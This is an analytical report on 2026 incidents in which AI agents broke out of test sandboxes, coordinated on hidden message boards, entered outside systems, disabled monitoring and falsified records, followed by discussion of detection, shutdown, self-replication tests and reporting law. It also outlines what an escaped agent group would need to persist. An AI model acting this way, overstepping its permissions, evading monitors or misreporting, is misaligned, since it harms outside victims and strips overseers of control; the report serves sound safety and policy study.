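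| | DSEWiki | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activity | 24 May, first posts | 19 June | 11 July, start of the break-in |
| First notice by anyone | 2 June, by a moderator (day 9) | By 12 August, by OpenAI (day 54) | By 13 July, by Hugging Face (day 2) |
| Developer's discovery | Apparently 21 June (day 28) | By 12 August (day 54) | 19 July (day 8) |
| Notice to the victim | None known | 10 September (day 83) | 20 July (day 9) |
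| Publication | 4 September, by outside researchers (day 103) | 24 September (day 97) | 16 July, by Hugging Face (day 5); 21 July, by OpenAI (day 10) |

The least certain date is when OpenAI discovered the wiki activity. collusion.wiki infers 21 June from visits by internet addresses registered to the company. Reuters, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the activity "weeks" before 4 September, but 21 June was almost 11 weeks before. Both could be true if the staff who looked at the wiki in June did not tell senior managers. Quite a few people probably knew, though, because 33 employee addresses visited on a single day in late June.

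Other developers have been slow too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a break-in by its Gemini model in May. The article's author has an interest in the subject as an executive at a security company, but the dates come from the developers. His figure of 84 days for the Medicare notice is a day too long because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

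Any such comparison includes only intrusions that somebody eventually found. If others remain undiscovered, the typical delay is longer than these figures show.

### Who noticed, and why others did not

The wiki's moderator started deleting the agents' pages on 2 June, contrary to the claim in The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed the activity until late August. But he had little reason to raise an alarm. Gulf News reports that the pages looked like spam. About half the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name.

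OpenAI had much better information, since it held the agents' instructions and logs. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked the company in a letter how it failed to notice that its agents had posted nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. Once it noticed, OpenAI treated the episode as a research matter, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This probably affected who heard about it, because a security team has staff on call and a routine for warning outsiders.

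Outside volunteers can find this kind of activity but can't stop it. By 10 September, a group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, Axios reports. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could not tell which company ran most of the agents.

Nobody noticed the Medicare break-in while it was happening. OpenAI found it during a review of old runs and told Services Australia 29 days later. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and the message went unread for almost 36 hours, according to Information Age. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

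Hugging Face was the first to notice the July attack, but it did not know who the attacker was. OpenAI had several earlier chances to recognise the problem:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop.
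- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had made a server fail, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day.
- On 17 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.

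Representative Casar's office wrote to OpenAI that the company had allowed its evaluations to continue after both alerts. This is a little harsh about the second alert, since OpenAI did interrupt the tests and repair the server. But the repair did not address why agents kept returning to the server, and OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not see the message board's significance at the time.

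Detection tools therefore worked at least twice before the attack, but people misjudged what the tools had found. The setting probably made that mistake easier, because signs of hacking during a hacking test look like the test working as planned. The alert that led to the discovery, on 19 July, came from the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without that second incident, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

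Detection seems to have improved since. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that when two coding agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring in early October, the company detected each case the same day.

### What a delay costs

Delay matters most when a group is growing. If a group doubles every d days, in T days it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d).

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. A group that doubled every day would have grown 256-fold (2⁸) in that time. The next table applies the same formula to three of the delays above. All the doubling times are invented.

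| Delay before someone notices | Doubling every day | Doubling every 4 days | Doubling every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (Hugging Face) | 4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 8 days (OpenAI, July attack) | 256 times | 4 times | 1.5 times |
| 28 days (OpenAI, wiki) | 268 million times | 128 times | 4 times |

Extending such a curve too far produces absurd figures like 268 million, because real groups run out of computers they can enter, credentials they can find or agents that can join. On 11 July, for example, the share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack more than doubled twice, but it could not double again because it had passed 90%.

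Early growth matters because responders can clean only so many computers a day, so a single day's delay can decide whether they stop the spread. Suppose agents have taken over 100 computers, the number doubles every day, and responders can clean 1,000 a day. If the responders start after three days, they face 800 computers. Over the next day the number doubles to 1,600 and they clean 1,000, which leaves 600, and they finish two days later. If they start after four days, they face 1,600 computers. The number doubles to 3,200 and they clean 1,000, which leaves 2,200. That is more than when they started, and the number keeps growing.

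In June, agents created about four pages on DSEWiki for each one the moderator deleted. To keep up, he would have had to delete pages about four times as fast. The posts stopped when somebody, probably at OpenAI, stopped the agents.

### Why OpenAI could shut its agents down

The agents in all three cases ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could stop every copy without having to find any on other people's systems. Even so, its July shutdown took ten days from the first alert.

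In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked the hacking test and cut off the research sandboxes from outside networks. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped training and running models derived from it. Staff then found another version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had full access to its own computers but still missed this running copy for six days after the 23 July report.

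OpenAI's shutdown prevented further attacks but did not end the one on Hugging Face, which had already cut the agents off itself.

The agents had run programs on outside machines to carry out commands, but the models that chose the commands stayed at OpenAI. Once the company stopped the models, any program left behind could at most repeat its last commands or wait for new ones. If a copy of the model had been running on somebody else's computer, OpenAI could not have switched it off.

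### What a group would need to survive elsewhere

A self-sustaining group is one that keeps running after its developer tries to stop it. Such a group would need four things:

- It needs a copy of a model. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training produces. Agents could copy weights out of a developer's systems, or download a model whose developer has published them.
- It needs computing power. The most capable models run on servers with specialised AI chips, which are far more powerful than the home computers, cameras and routers that criminals usually hijack.
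- It needs money or stolen access. If a server costs $20 an hour and can run 50 agents at once (both figures are invented), 1,000 agents cost $9,600 a day.
- It needs concealment. Whoever pays for the servers would eventually notice the bill, and the company that owns them can cut the power.

Agents could avoid the first two needs by using stolen credentials to run a developer's model over the internet. But the developer could cancel the credentials, so the group would not be self-sustaining. Developers can't cut off access this way when a model's weights are published. RAND's Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, and recommend that governments and developers share information on who has large amounts of computing power.

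In September 2026, Dario Amodei forecast that a swarm of agents could hold the internet with a persistent botnet within six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has hijacked and controls, usually without their owners' knowledge.

The botnet itself is plausible. In July, agents showed several of the necessary skills, including finding credentials, taking over machines and using access that earlier agents had left behind. People have also built persistent botnets without AI. Police from several countries took over the servers of one criminal botnet, Emotet, in January 2021, and it was back by November.

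It is less clear that a group of agents could keep control of a botnet against a determined response. Most hijacked devices could pass on traffic but could not run a capable model, so the agents would depend on a much smaller number of powerful servers. Many of these belong to a few cloud companies, which can shut them down. There is also little evidence that agents would have a motive to keep a botnet. The agents in July wanted to pass a test, and none of the accounts of the three cases mentions an agent copying its own weights to an outside computer or trying to keep running after its task. Amodei sees unreleased models, so he may have evidence that outsiders lack, but he said only that such a botnet "could" happen, which gives no probability and would be hard to disprove.

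A group of agents that directs a botnet from stolen cloud accounts seems more likely than one that survives indefinitely. The botnet could still cause weeks of disruption, because responders would have to find and close each account.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. His *Control Inversion* (2025) emphasises how much faster very advanced AI would be than the people overseeing it. It compares these overseers to a chief executive who thinks and acts far more slowly than the staff, so that by the time the executive has read a report and replied, the company has moved on. One objection is that this scenario concerns systems much more capable than those of 2026. Another is that Hugging Face's human staff, though slower than the agents, cut them off within about two days.

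Slow responses are already a problem. OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread for nearly three times as long as the agents at Hugging Face took to gain administrator-level access. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a US government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

### Tests of self-replication

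AISI has tested AI models on some of the tasks a self-sustaining group of agents would have to do. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 kinds of task in four areas: obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, starting copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of nine of the 20.

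The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers require and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

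A model that scores highly on separate tasks may still fail to complete the whole sequence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of succeeding in each of the four areas, independently of the others. It would succeed in all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴), but with 20 attempts it would have about a 94% chance of doing so at least once. The 94% figure assumes that the model can make all 20 attempts, and a developer that notices the first failure can prevent the rest.

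Models from late 2026 complete simulated attacks on company networks that earlier models could not, so they would probably also be better at replication. AISI's 2025 conclusion therefore offers little reassurance about current models.

A model that is able to spread may not try to. The Institute for Security and Technology cites controlled experiments in which models tried to copy their weights to outside servers to preserve their goals. Such experiments usually give the model an unusually strong reason and an easy opportunity to do this, so they show that the behaviour can happen, but not how often it would.

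### Plans for an emergency

RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology both published proposals before the 2026 break-ins, and the July attack is a reasonable test of them.

Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They say developers should write down when staff must escalate an incident, practise escalating one, and prepare ways to contain agents quickly. They also say governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

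The escalation rules would probably have helped most in July. OpenAI's staff had the evidence on 27 June but had to decide for themselves what it meant. They would not have had to decide if a rule had required them to stop any run in which agents communicated without approval, whatever the apparent cause. Such a rule would also stop some harmless runs, and developers can measure how often in practice drills.

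The Institute for Security and Technology borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming attack in advance and then watch for them. Its list has seven indicators:

- scheming, the hidden pursuit of unauthorised goals
- manipulation, which includes working with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
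- pursuit of a goal that differs from the intended one
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The July attack showed at least three of these indicators. Agents coordinated on a forbidden channel, took credentials and computing resources, and in some cases falsified records. Three indicators in a single case is one of the criteria for level 4 on the institute's scale of warning signs. However, the scale mostly counts incidents in systems in normal use, and the July attack happened during a test. A revised scale should give more weight to tests, since the largest incidents of 2026 happened during them.

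The institute also ran two exercises in which participants responded to a simulated loss of control. It found that policymakers knew much less about the problem than people at AI companies. An official who first hears of the idea during an emergency will probably lose time, as Services Australia did with a much simpler notice.

In October the US standards agency NIST, the intelligence agency NSA, and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include deciding in advance when to shut agents down, keeping the evidence, and checking that monitoring and containment work before restarting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should restart agents only if senior leaders accept the risk. If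 OpenAI had followed that practice on 7 July, its leaders would at least have had to ask what the agents had been doing on the server.

To address self-sustaining groups, the advice also calls for developers to watch closely for ways agents could copy a model's weights or run a model without monitoring, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

One gap in the document is that its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an outsider caused through prompt injection, although these could spread between agents just as quickly. TechRadar also objects that the document addresses developers, even though most victims, including Hugging Face and Services Australia, were not testing agents.

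### What the law requires developers to report

Developers have some legal duties to report incidents, but these are far too narrow to cover the events of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation requires developers to disclose incidents like the one on the wiki. California has a reporting law, but it is unlikely to apply to that incident.

| Place | Status | Whom developers must tell | How quickly |
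|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| European Union | In force | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law shortens the limit to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it counts a loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. None of the three cases clearly meets either condition. New York's law builds on California's, so few incidents may fall under its shorter deadline as well.

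The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI and several other developers have signed sets the deadlines. Signatories have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved.

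If OpenAI learned of the wiki activity on 21 June and the 15-day limit applied, its report was due by 6 July, five days before the attack on Hugging Face. The report might have led a regulator to ask whether other agents were doing the same. It also might not have, because OpenAI disputes that the wiki episode was a security incident, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties only in August.

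The United States has no general federal law requiring AI companies to report incidents. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes a Senate bill, still in committee, that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any incident that poses an acute risk to national security. OpenAI now publishes cases of model misalignment under its own rules, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but it can change those rules at any time.

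Reporting deadlines that start at discovery don't speed up detection. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the agency would still have learned of the break-in 57 days after it happened. Such a deadline would have made a bigger difference in the wiki case, where 75 days passed between OpenAI's apparent discovery and publication.

Under these three laws, the report also goes to a government, not to the owner of the system that agents entered. Data breach laws may require notice when someone takes personal data, but OpenAI found no sign of that in the Medicare case. The US agencies recommend that developers coordinate with affected parties, but developers don't have to. Website owners should therefore keep access records for longer than the delays seen in 2026. An owner who deletes logs after 60 days would have had no record of the incident when a notice arrived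 on day 83.

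## Which point of failure matters most

People who have studied the 2026 incidents disagree about which weakness to fix first. Some blame how developers train their models, while others blame the sandboxes, the connections between agents, the state of infrastructure or slow detection. Many recommend a fix that their own profession would carry out. That is no reason to reject the fix, but it makes their priorities hard to compare.

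### What training teaches the model

People who think training is the most important point of failure believe the other barriers only delay a model that keeps trying to get past them. Scott Alexander explains why in Astral Codex Ten. Early language models mostly learned to predict text, so they imitated people, including helpful ones. To build agents, developers added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and other tasks. Alexander argues that this gives a model the goals of completing the current task, repeating whatever worked in the past and gaining abilities that would make it more successful.

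When a model repeats what worked in the past, its behavior can look odd. Alexander gives the example of GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

If Alexander is right, closing one gap does not stop models from looking for others, and each new model is better at finding them. Toner (2026), who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent one.

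The best evidence for this view is that serious unauthorised communication rose during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication overall stayed about as common throughout, so the rise was not simply due to agents exchanging more such messages. Training is the obvious explanation, although the mix of tasks may also have changed.

Even if training is the cause, relying on a fix there may be unwise because developers can't easily tell whether it has worked. The essay *Asking Nicely* points out that models that seem more aligned after an incident may not be. A model that had learned to hide its misconduct would also produce fewer visible cases. According to OpenAI, it is also hard to decide which shortcuts training should discourage, because users sometimes want an unexpected shortcut.

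Supporters can reply that developers should study training more closely. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to find out what motives drove the agents and how training produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Better training can make oversteps rarer, but until that work produces reliable results, an operator should not count on training to keep an agent out of an important system.

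### Sandboxes and permissions

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks the July agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in sandboxes whose security was "extremely lax". "No security engineer would ever let that system run," he says in Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, calls the attack an example of negligence. His criticism carries some weight because he sits on a council that advises OpenAI on risk.

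Misra's explanation is partly about training, since he also says the agents communicated because they were rewarded for it. He differs from Alexander mainly over the remedy. Misra considers this a known engineering problem, while Alexander thinks it is the early stage of a problem that engineers may not be able to contain.

Some security professionals say such escapes are not new. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios (*AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, 2026) that in 2019 a prototype agent left his co-founder's home network through a misconfigured firewall and began scanning other systems. He accuses the leading AI companies of fear-mongering. His example shows that an agent needs little skill to escape if the barrier is badly set up, but it leaves open whether a well-built barrier would hold against a much more capable agent.

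Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's account of models too capable to contain also works as an advertisement, and that it steers politicians towards emergency shutdown powers instead of ordinary rules. Her preferred rules include independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. These would be useful even if AI systems never became more dangerous than they are now.

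The Loss of Control Playbook makes a broader case for restricting agents. Stix and colleagues would ideally base safeguards on what an AI system can do and tends to do. But experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make up those abilities, or at what level they become dangerous. The Playbook therefore concentrates on three things that people can change without settling those questions:

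- Deployment context is the job an AI system does and the place where it does it. Scanning old documents for an army carries much less risk than helping it select targets.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world. With access to email it can contact people, and with access to cloud accounts it may be able to give itself more computing power.
- Permissions are what the system has authority to do with those resources. An agent might be able to open a social media site to read posts but have no permission to publish any.

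An operator should ask whether the task requires each affordance and what else that affordance would make possible. For example, an agent that looks up reservoir levels has to read web pages but doesn't need an email account. The operator should then reduce permissions to the minimum and consider how a failure could spread through connected systems. Stix and colleagues would reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

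Removing an agent's ability to do something is usually safer than withholding permission to do it. The July agents had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but they could reach it.

Restrictions also help with failures that have nothing to do with a model's goals. Stix and colleagues mention that GPT-2 and GPT-3 gave strange answers to some rare strings of characters. When asked about one of these strings, a model explained the word "distribute" instead. Better goals would not have prevented that, but narrow permissions limit the damage such an error could do.

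The Playbook acknowledges two weaknesses in its approach. Restrictions make an AI system less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to loosen them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to grant more access, or get around the restrictions in unforeseen ways. Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could get, enough access that only a malfunction is needed for a loss of control. They therefore present restrictions as a way to reduce the risk now and in the near future, not as a permanent solution.

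The July agents had already used flaws that nobody knew about, so even a careful engineer could not have fixed them in advance. In response, OpenAI plans to put high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a flaw in one should not open the whole route. This is a good plan as long as the layers really are separate.

Acting now may also take longer than it sounds. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that leading AI companies have only planned several basic controls, such as limiting internet access to approved addresses and preventing systems from being exposed to the internet by accident. This supports Misra's complaint, since much of the easy work remains undone.

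### The connections between agents

Researchers who study groups of agents object to judging each agent separately. Reid and colleagues warn that a population of agents can gain abilities that no single agent has and nobody approved. Finding that one agent is safe is therefore weak evidence that 1,000 copies that can exchange messages will be safe.

The July attack is their best example, because without the message board each agent would have had to find the credentials and security flaws itself. Closing such a channel also seems to achieve a lot for little effort in the earlier example of 1,000 agents, where it cut the average number that knew a forbidden route from 865 to two.

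But an agent can break into a system without help from other agents. The agent at the Medicare portal had no known help, and neither did several of the agents in Irregular's tests. If single agents can already enter outside systems, closing channels will reduce the size of an incident more than its likelihood.

Multi-agent researchers can accept this and still argue that the number of agents involved determines whether an incident threatens infrastructure. A security team can handle one intruder much more easily than hundreds that share their discoveries. The number of connections is also likely to grow as companies use agents to deal with suppliers and customers. The Cloud Security Alliance likens any organisation whose agents have credentials and network access to the owner of a small chemical plant, because an accident can harm outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

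Companies can't simply cut these connections, however, because cooperation is often the reason they use several agents. OpenAI says that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. Operators can close hidden channels with little effect on the work, but they need to check what passes through official channels, which takes more time and computing power.

### Fragile infrastructure and slow patching

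Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes in Power Magazine that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an attack. He also expects a glut of unsupported software this year, as suppliers concentrate on securing their current versions and drop older ones. He argues that future infrastructure will face agents more capable than today's.

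Siemens Energy has a commercial interest in selling security to these companies. Simonovich's two figures also measure different things. An intruder can exploit one weakness in minutes and still need weeks to cause a lasting outage. The time a utility takes to install a fix would be a fairer comparison, and Business Standard reports that this can take years at small companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems.

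The case for hardening infrastructure is strongest because it gives some protection whatever the cause of a failure. It helps against any developer's model, including models that anyone can download, as well as against criminals and some ordinary faults. The November ground stop and the Virginia data-centre events did not require AI. Thapa and colleagues, who surveyed AI in critical infrastructure, reach the related conclusion that the most effective defences rarely involve the model alone. They recommend measures that limit how far a failure can reach, make it easier to see and preserve people's ability to intervene.

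Simonovich admits that almost nobody has the money or staff to upgrade everything at once, and that developers' time and AI computing costs will be constraints. AI could help with the upgrades, but not every defender can use the best models. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the July attack because both companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

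Defensive agents can create risks of their own. Researchers at AI Now found that attackers could use prompt injection to turn popular AI agents against people using them to check third-party software for security problems.

Simonovich's reply is that operators can isolate the equipment they can't upgrade. That makes the task smaller, though still enormous.

Hardening may matter less for accidents in which agents move from a lookup task into a power grid than it does for deliberate attacks. Anthony Aguirre told Business Standard that an AI system might have no clear motive to break into a hospital, but that a criminal or a hostile government using AI might. A utility should prepare for both, and most of the preparations are the same.

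### Late detection and disclosure

Toner thinks governments' focus on testing models before release comes too late, because companies are already using their most capable models internally by then. She writes that no existing policy on advanced AI would have required anyone to tell the public or a government about the July attack, though the EU's reporting rules may be an exception. She suggests running the usual release tests on the best internal model every three months. In the longer term, governments could place inspectors inside AI companies, as financial regulators do at major banks.

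The main argument for this approach is that an operator that notices a fault early can stop it at whatever link it has reached. OpenAI says it has since installed monitoring that examines the reasoning its models write down, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, OpenAI was assessing its own system and already knew what to look for.

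OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, an agent could have an hour after detection before anyone stops it. In Booz Allen's lab, a model got from the edge of a factory network into the control zone in 16 minutes. An alert also achieves little if staff let the work continue, as they did in June after correctly tracing the activity to a hacking test.

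Automatic shutdown would partly address this objection, and OpenAI says it is building tools to end a test if nobody responds. But automatic shutdown would also stop some harmless work, so developers may be tempted to set the threshold for shutdown too high.

Disclosure lets other developers use what one developer has detected. If one developer reports that its agents learned to use an obscure server as a message board, every other developer can check its own servers. This helps only if the report arrives before the next incident and readers act on it.

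### The five answers in a simple model

Suppose a company gives a large batch of agents a difficult task. The chance that any of them oversteps is 0.5, the chance that the behaviour then spreads is 0.5, and the chance that agents then enter an outside system is 0.2. From there, they have a 0.1 chance of reaching equipment or a service that infrastructure depends on, and a 0.2 chance of starting a cascade. All of these numbers are invented. If the links are independent, the chance of the full chain is

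0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001,

or one in 1,000.

Halving any factor halves the result, so the priority depends on how far a measure can lower a factor, what it costs and how many systems it protects, not on how likely a failure is alone. The table gives one invented improvement for each of the five answers.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Chance of the full chain | What it protects against |
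|---|---|---|---|
| Better training | Overstepping falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 1 in 2,000 | Agents that use one developer's model |
| Tighter sandboxes and permissions | Entry falls from 0.2 to 0.05 | 1 in 4,000 | One operator's agents |
| Closing hidden channels | Spread falls from 0.5 to 0.1 | 1 in 5,000 | One operator's agents |
| Separating control systems | Reach falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | 1 in 2,000 | Any intruder, at one utility |
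| Faster detection | Each factor after overstepping falls by 30% | About 1 in 4,200 | Agents that the operator monitors |

The order depends entirely on the assumed effects, so the table doesn't establish which measure is best. It does show that a measure with a modest effect on several links can lower the overall chance more than one that halves a single link. Training might also affect several links, because an agent that has learned to stop at a refusal should be less likely to overstep, to copy another agent's workaround or to break in. If better training halved the first three factors, the chance would fall to one in 8,000.

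Cost can change the order again. Suppose a developer can halve overstepping for $100 million, while a utility can halve the chance that intruders reach its controls for $1 million. Applying the utility's fix at 1,000 utilities would cost $1 billion, ten times as much as the developer's fix, but the utilities would still be protected if another developer released a badly trained model.

The same numbers are also a reason to value disclosure. Agents break into an outside system in 5% of batches (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2), but only 2% of those break-ins cause a cascade (0.1 × 0.2). The first break-in would therefore probably cause no cascade, and it could serve as a warning, but only if someone noticed it and told the people who could prevent the next one.

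### When one failure brings the next

The multiplication is reliable only if each factor describes the situation after the earlier links have failed. People often estimate the factors from separate tests, which can miss a shared cause. For example, a utility might find that intruders in its office network rarely reach the controls. But if the agents got in with an administrator's password that also opens the control system, the fourth link is certain to fail once the third has. The chance of the full chain is then

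0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.01,

ten times as high as before. The first break-in would now lead to a cascade 20% of the time instead of 2%, so the utility would have less reason to expect a warning.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the more extreme example of ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the protections always failed under the same conditions, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, so having ten would be no safer than having one.

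Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions are common to several techniques. Examples include a sudden jump in AI capability and an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the cost or loss of performance that a safer system may involve. A rushed company could also loosen permissions and reduce monitoring, so commercial pressure might weaken most of the barriers in the pathway at once.

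Dung and Mai mainly analyze ways of training and designing models. They leave out monitoring and other outside controls, but consider these promising additions because they work so differently. This is a good argument against putting all effort into training, even for someone who believes that training is the root of the problem. Dung and Mai say researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses over one that fails less often but in the same conditions as the rest.

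The July attack involved a simpler shared cause. The same package server carried the agents' message board and played a part in their escape to the internet, so in the model's terms, one component affected both spread and entry. An operator that treated these as separate risks would have underestimated the chance of both happening together.

### A small chance repeated many times

A very small chance per run offers little comfort to a company with a great many runs. If the chance of a full chain is one in a million and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in a million runs is

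1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Halving the chance per run reduces this to 39%. With ten million runs, the chance is almost 100%, and halving the chance per run lowers it only to 99.3%. The expected number of disasters still falls from ten to five. To keep the risk below 1% over a million runs, a company would need a chance per run of about one in 100 million.

OpenAI attributes the July attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This combination may have been rare, but the company's review of past training and evaluation covered millions of runs, and at that scale it should expect rare combinations to occur.

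Copies of one model don't fail independently, so the real risk is more uneven than this formula suggests. There may be no disaster for a long time, then one that involves hundreds of agents. But because there are so many runs, measures that apply automatically to every run are still preferable to those that depend on a person making the right decision each time.

### Where the camps part

Much of the dispute depends on whether AI capability will outgrow containment. The training camp expects each new model to find gaps that its predecessors missed. The security camp replies that nobody has fairly tested a well-built sandbox, because the 2026 failures involved disabled safeguards, live internet connections or other mistakes. An independent team could test one by building the sandbox that security engineers recommend, giving successive models large budgets and impossible tasks, and counting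 the escapes. It would be evidence for the training camp if newer models escaped more often even after engineers had fixed every known fault, and for Misra's view if none escaped over several generations.

Such a test would need many runs. If no agent escaped in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 escapes in a million runs.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Business Standard that a takeover of the internet is unlikely anytime soon because the most capable models need massive data centres to run. Aguirre thinks an agent could get onto rented or hijacked hardware that its developer can't switch off. His view would be stronger if a capable model could run on ordinary computers, or could keep a stolen cloud account for weeks in a controlled test, while repeated failure in such tests would support Thickstun, at least for the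 models tested.

Both sides of the debate over whether failures share causes have examples but little systematic data. Operators could collect it by switching off one barrier in a test and recording whether the others still work. Suppose two barriers each fail in 100 of 1,000 tests. If they are independent, they should fail together in about ten. If they fail together in 80, they share a cause, and the operator should look for it before adding a third barrier. Incident reports would be more useful if they listed the barriers that held as well as those that failed. They mostly describe the route the fault took, which makes barriers look weaker than they may be.

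Whether infrastructure can be hardened in time depends on how quickly AI systems find weaknesses and how quickly operators fix or isolate them. If AI tools find 100 serious weaknesses a month in a manufacturer's equipment and the manufacturer fixes 60, it will have 480 unfixed weaknesses after a year (again, these numbers are invented). If it can fix 110 a month, it will gradually clear the backlog. Reliable figures on how long utilities take to install fixes, and how many have controls that anyone can reach from the internet, would settle more of the argument than another demonstration of an AI attack.

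Those figures have to include small operators, because a large power company installing fixes within days would be weak evidence that a small town's water utility can do the same. Evidence for optimism would be stronger if a group of ordinary small utilities disconnected their controls from the internet within a few months and kept the water running by hand during a drill. If they couldn't do this even with money and expert help, that would be a reason to put more effort into the earlier links, where a few AI developers can make changes that cover millions of agents.
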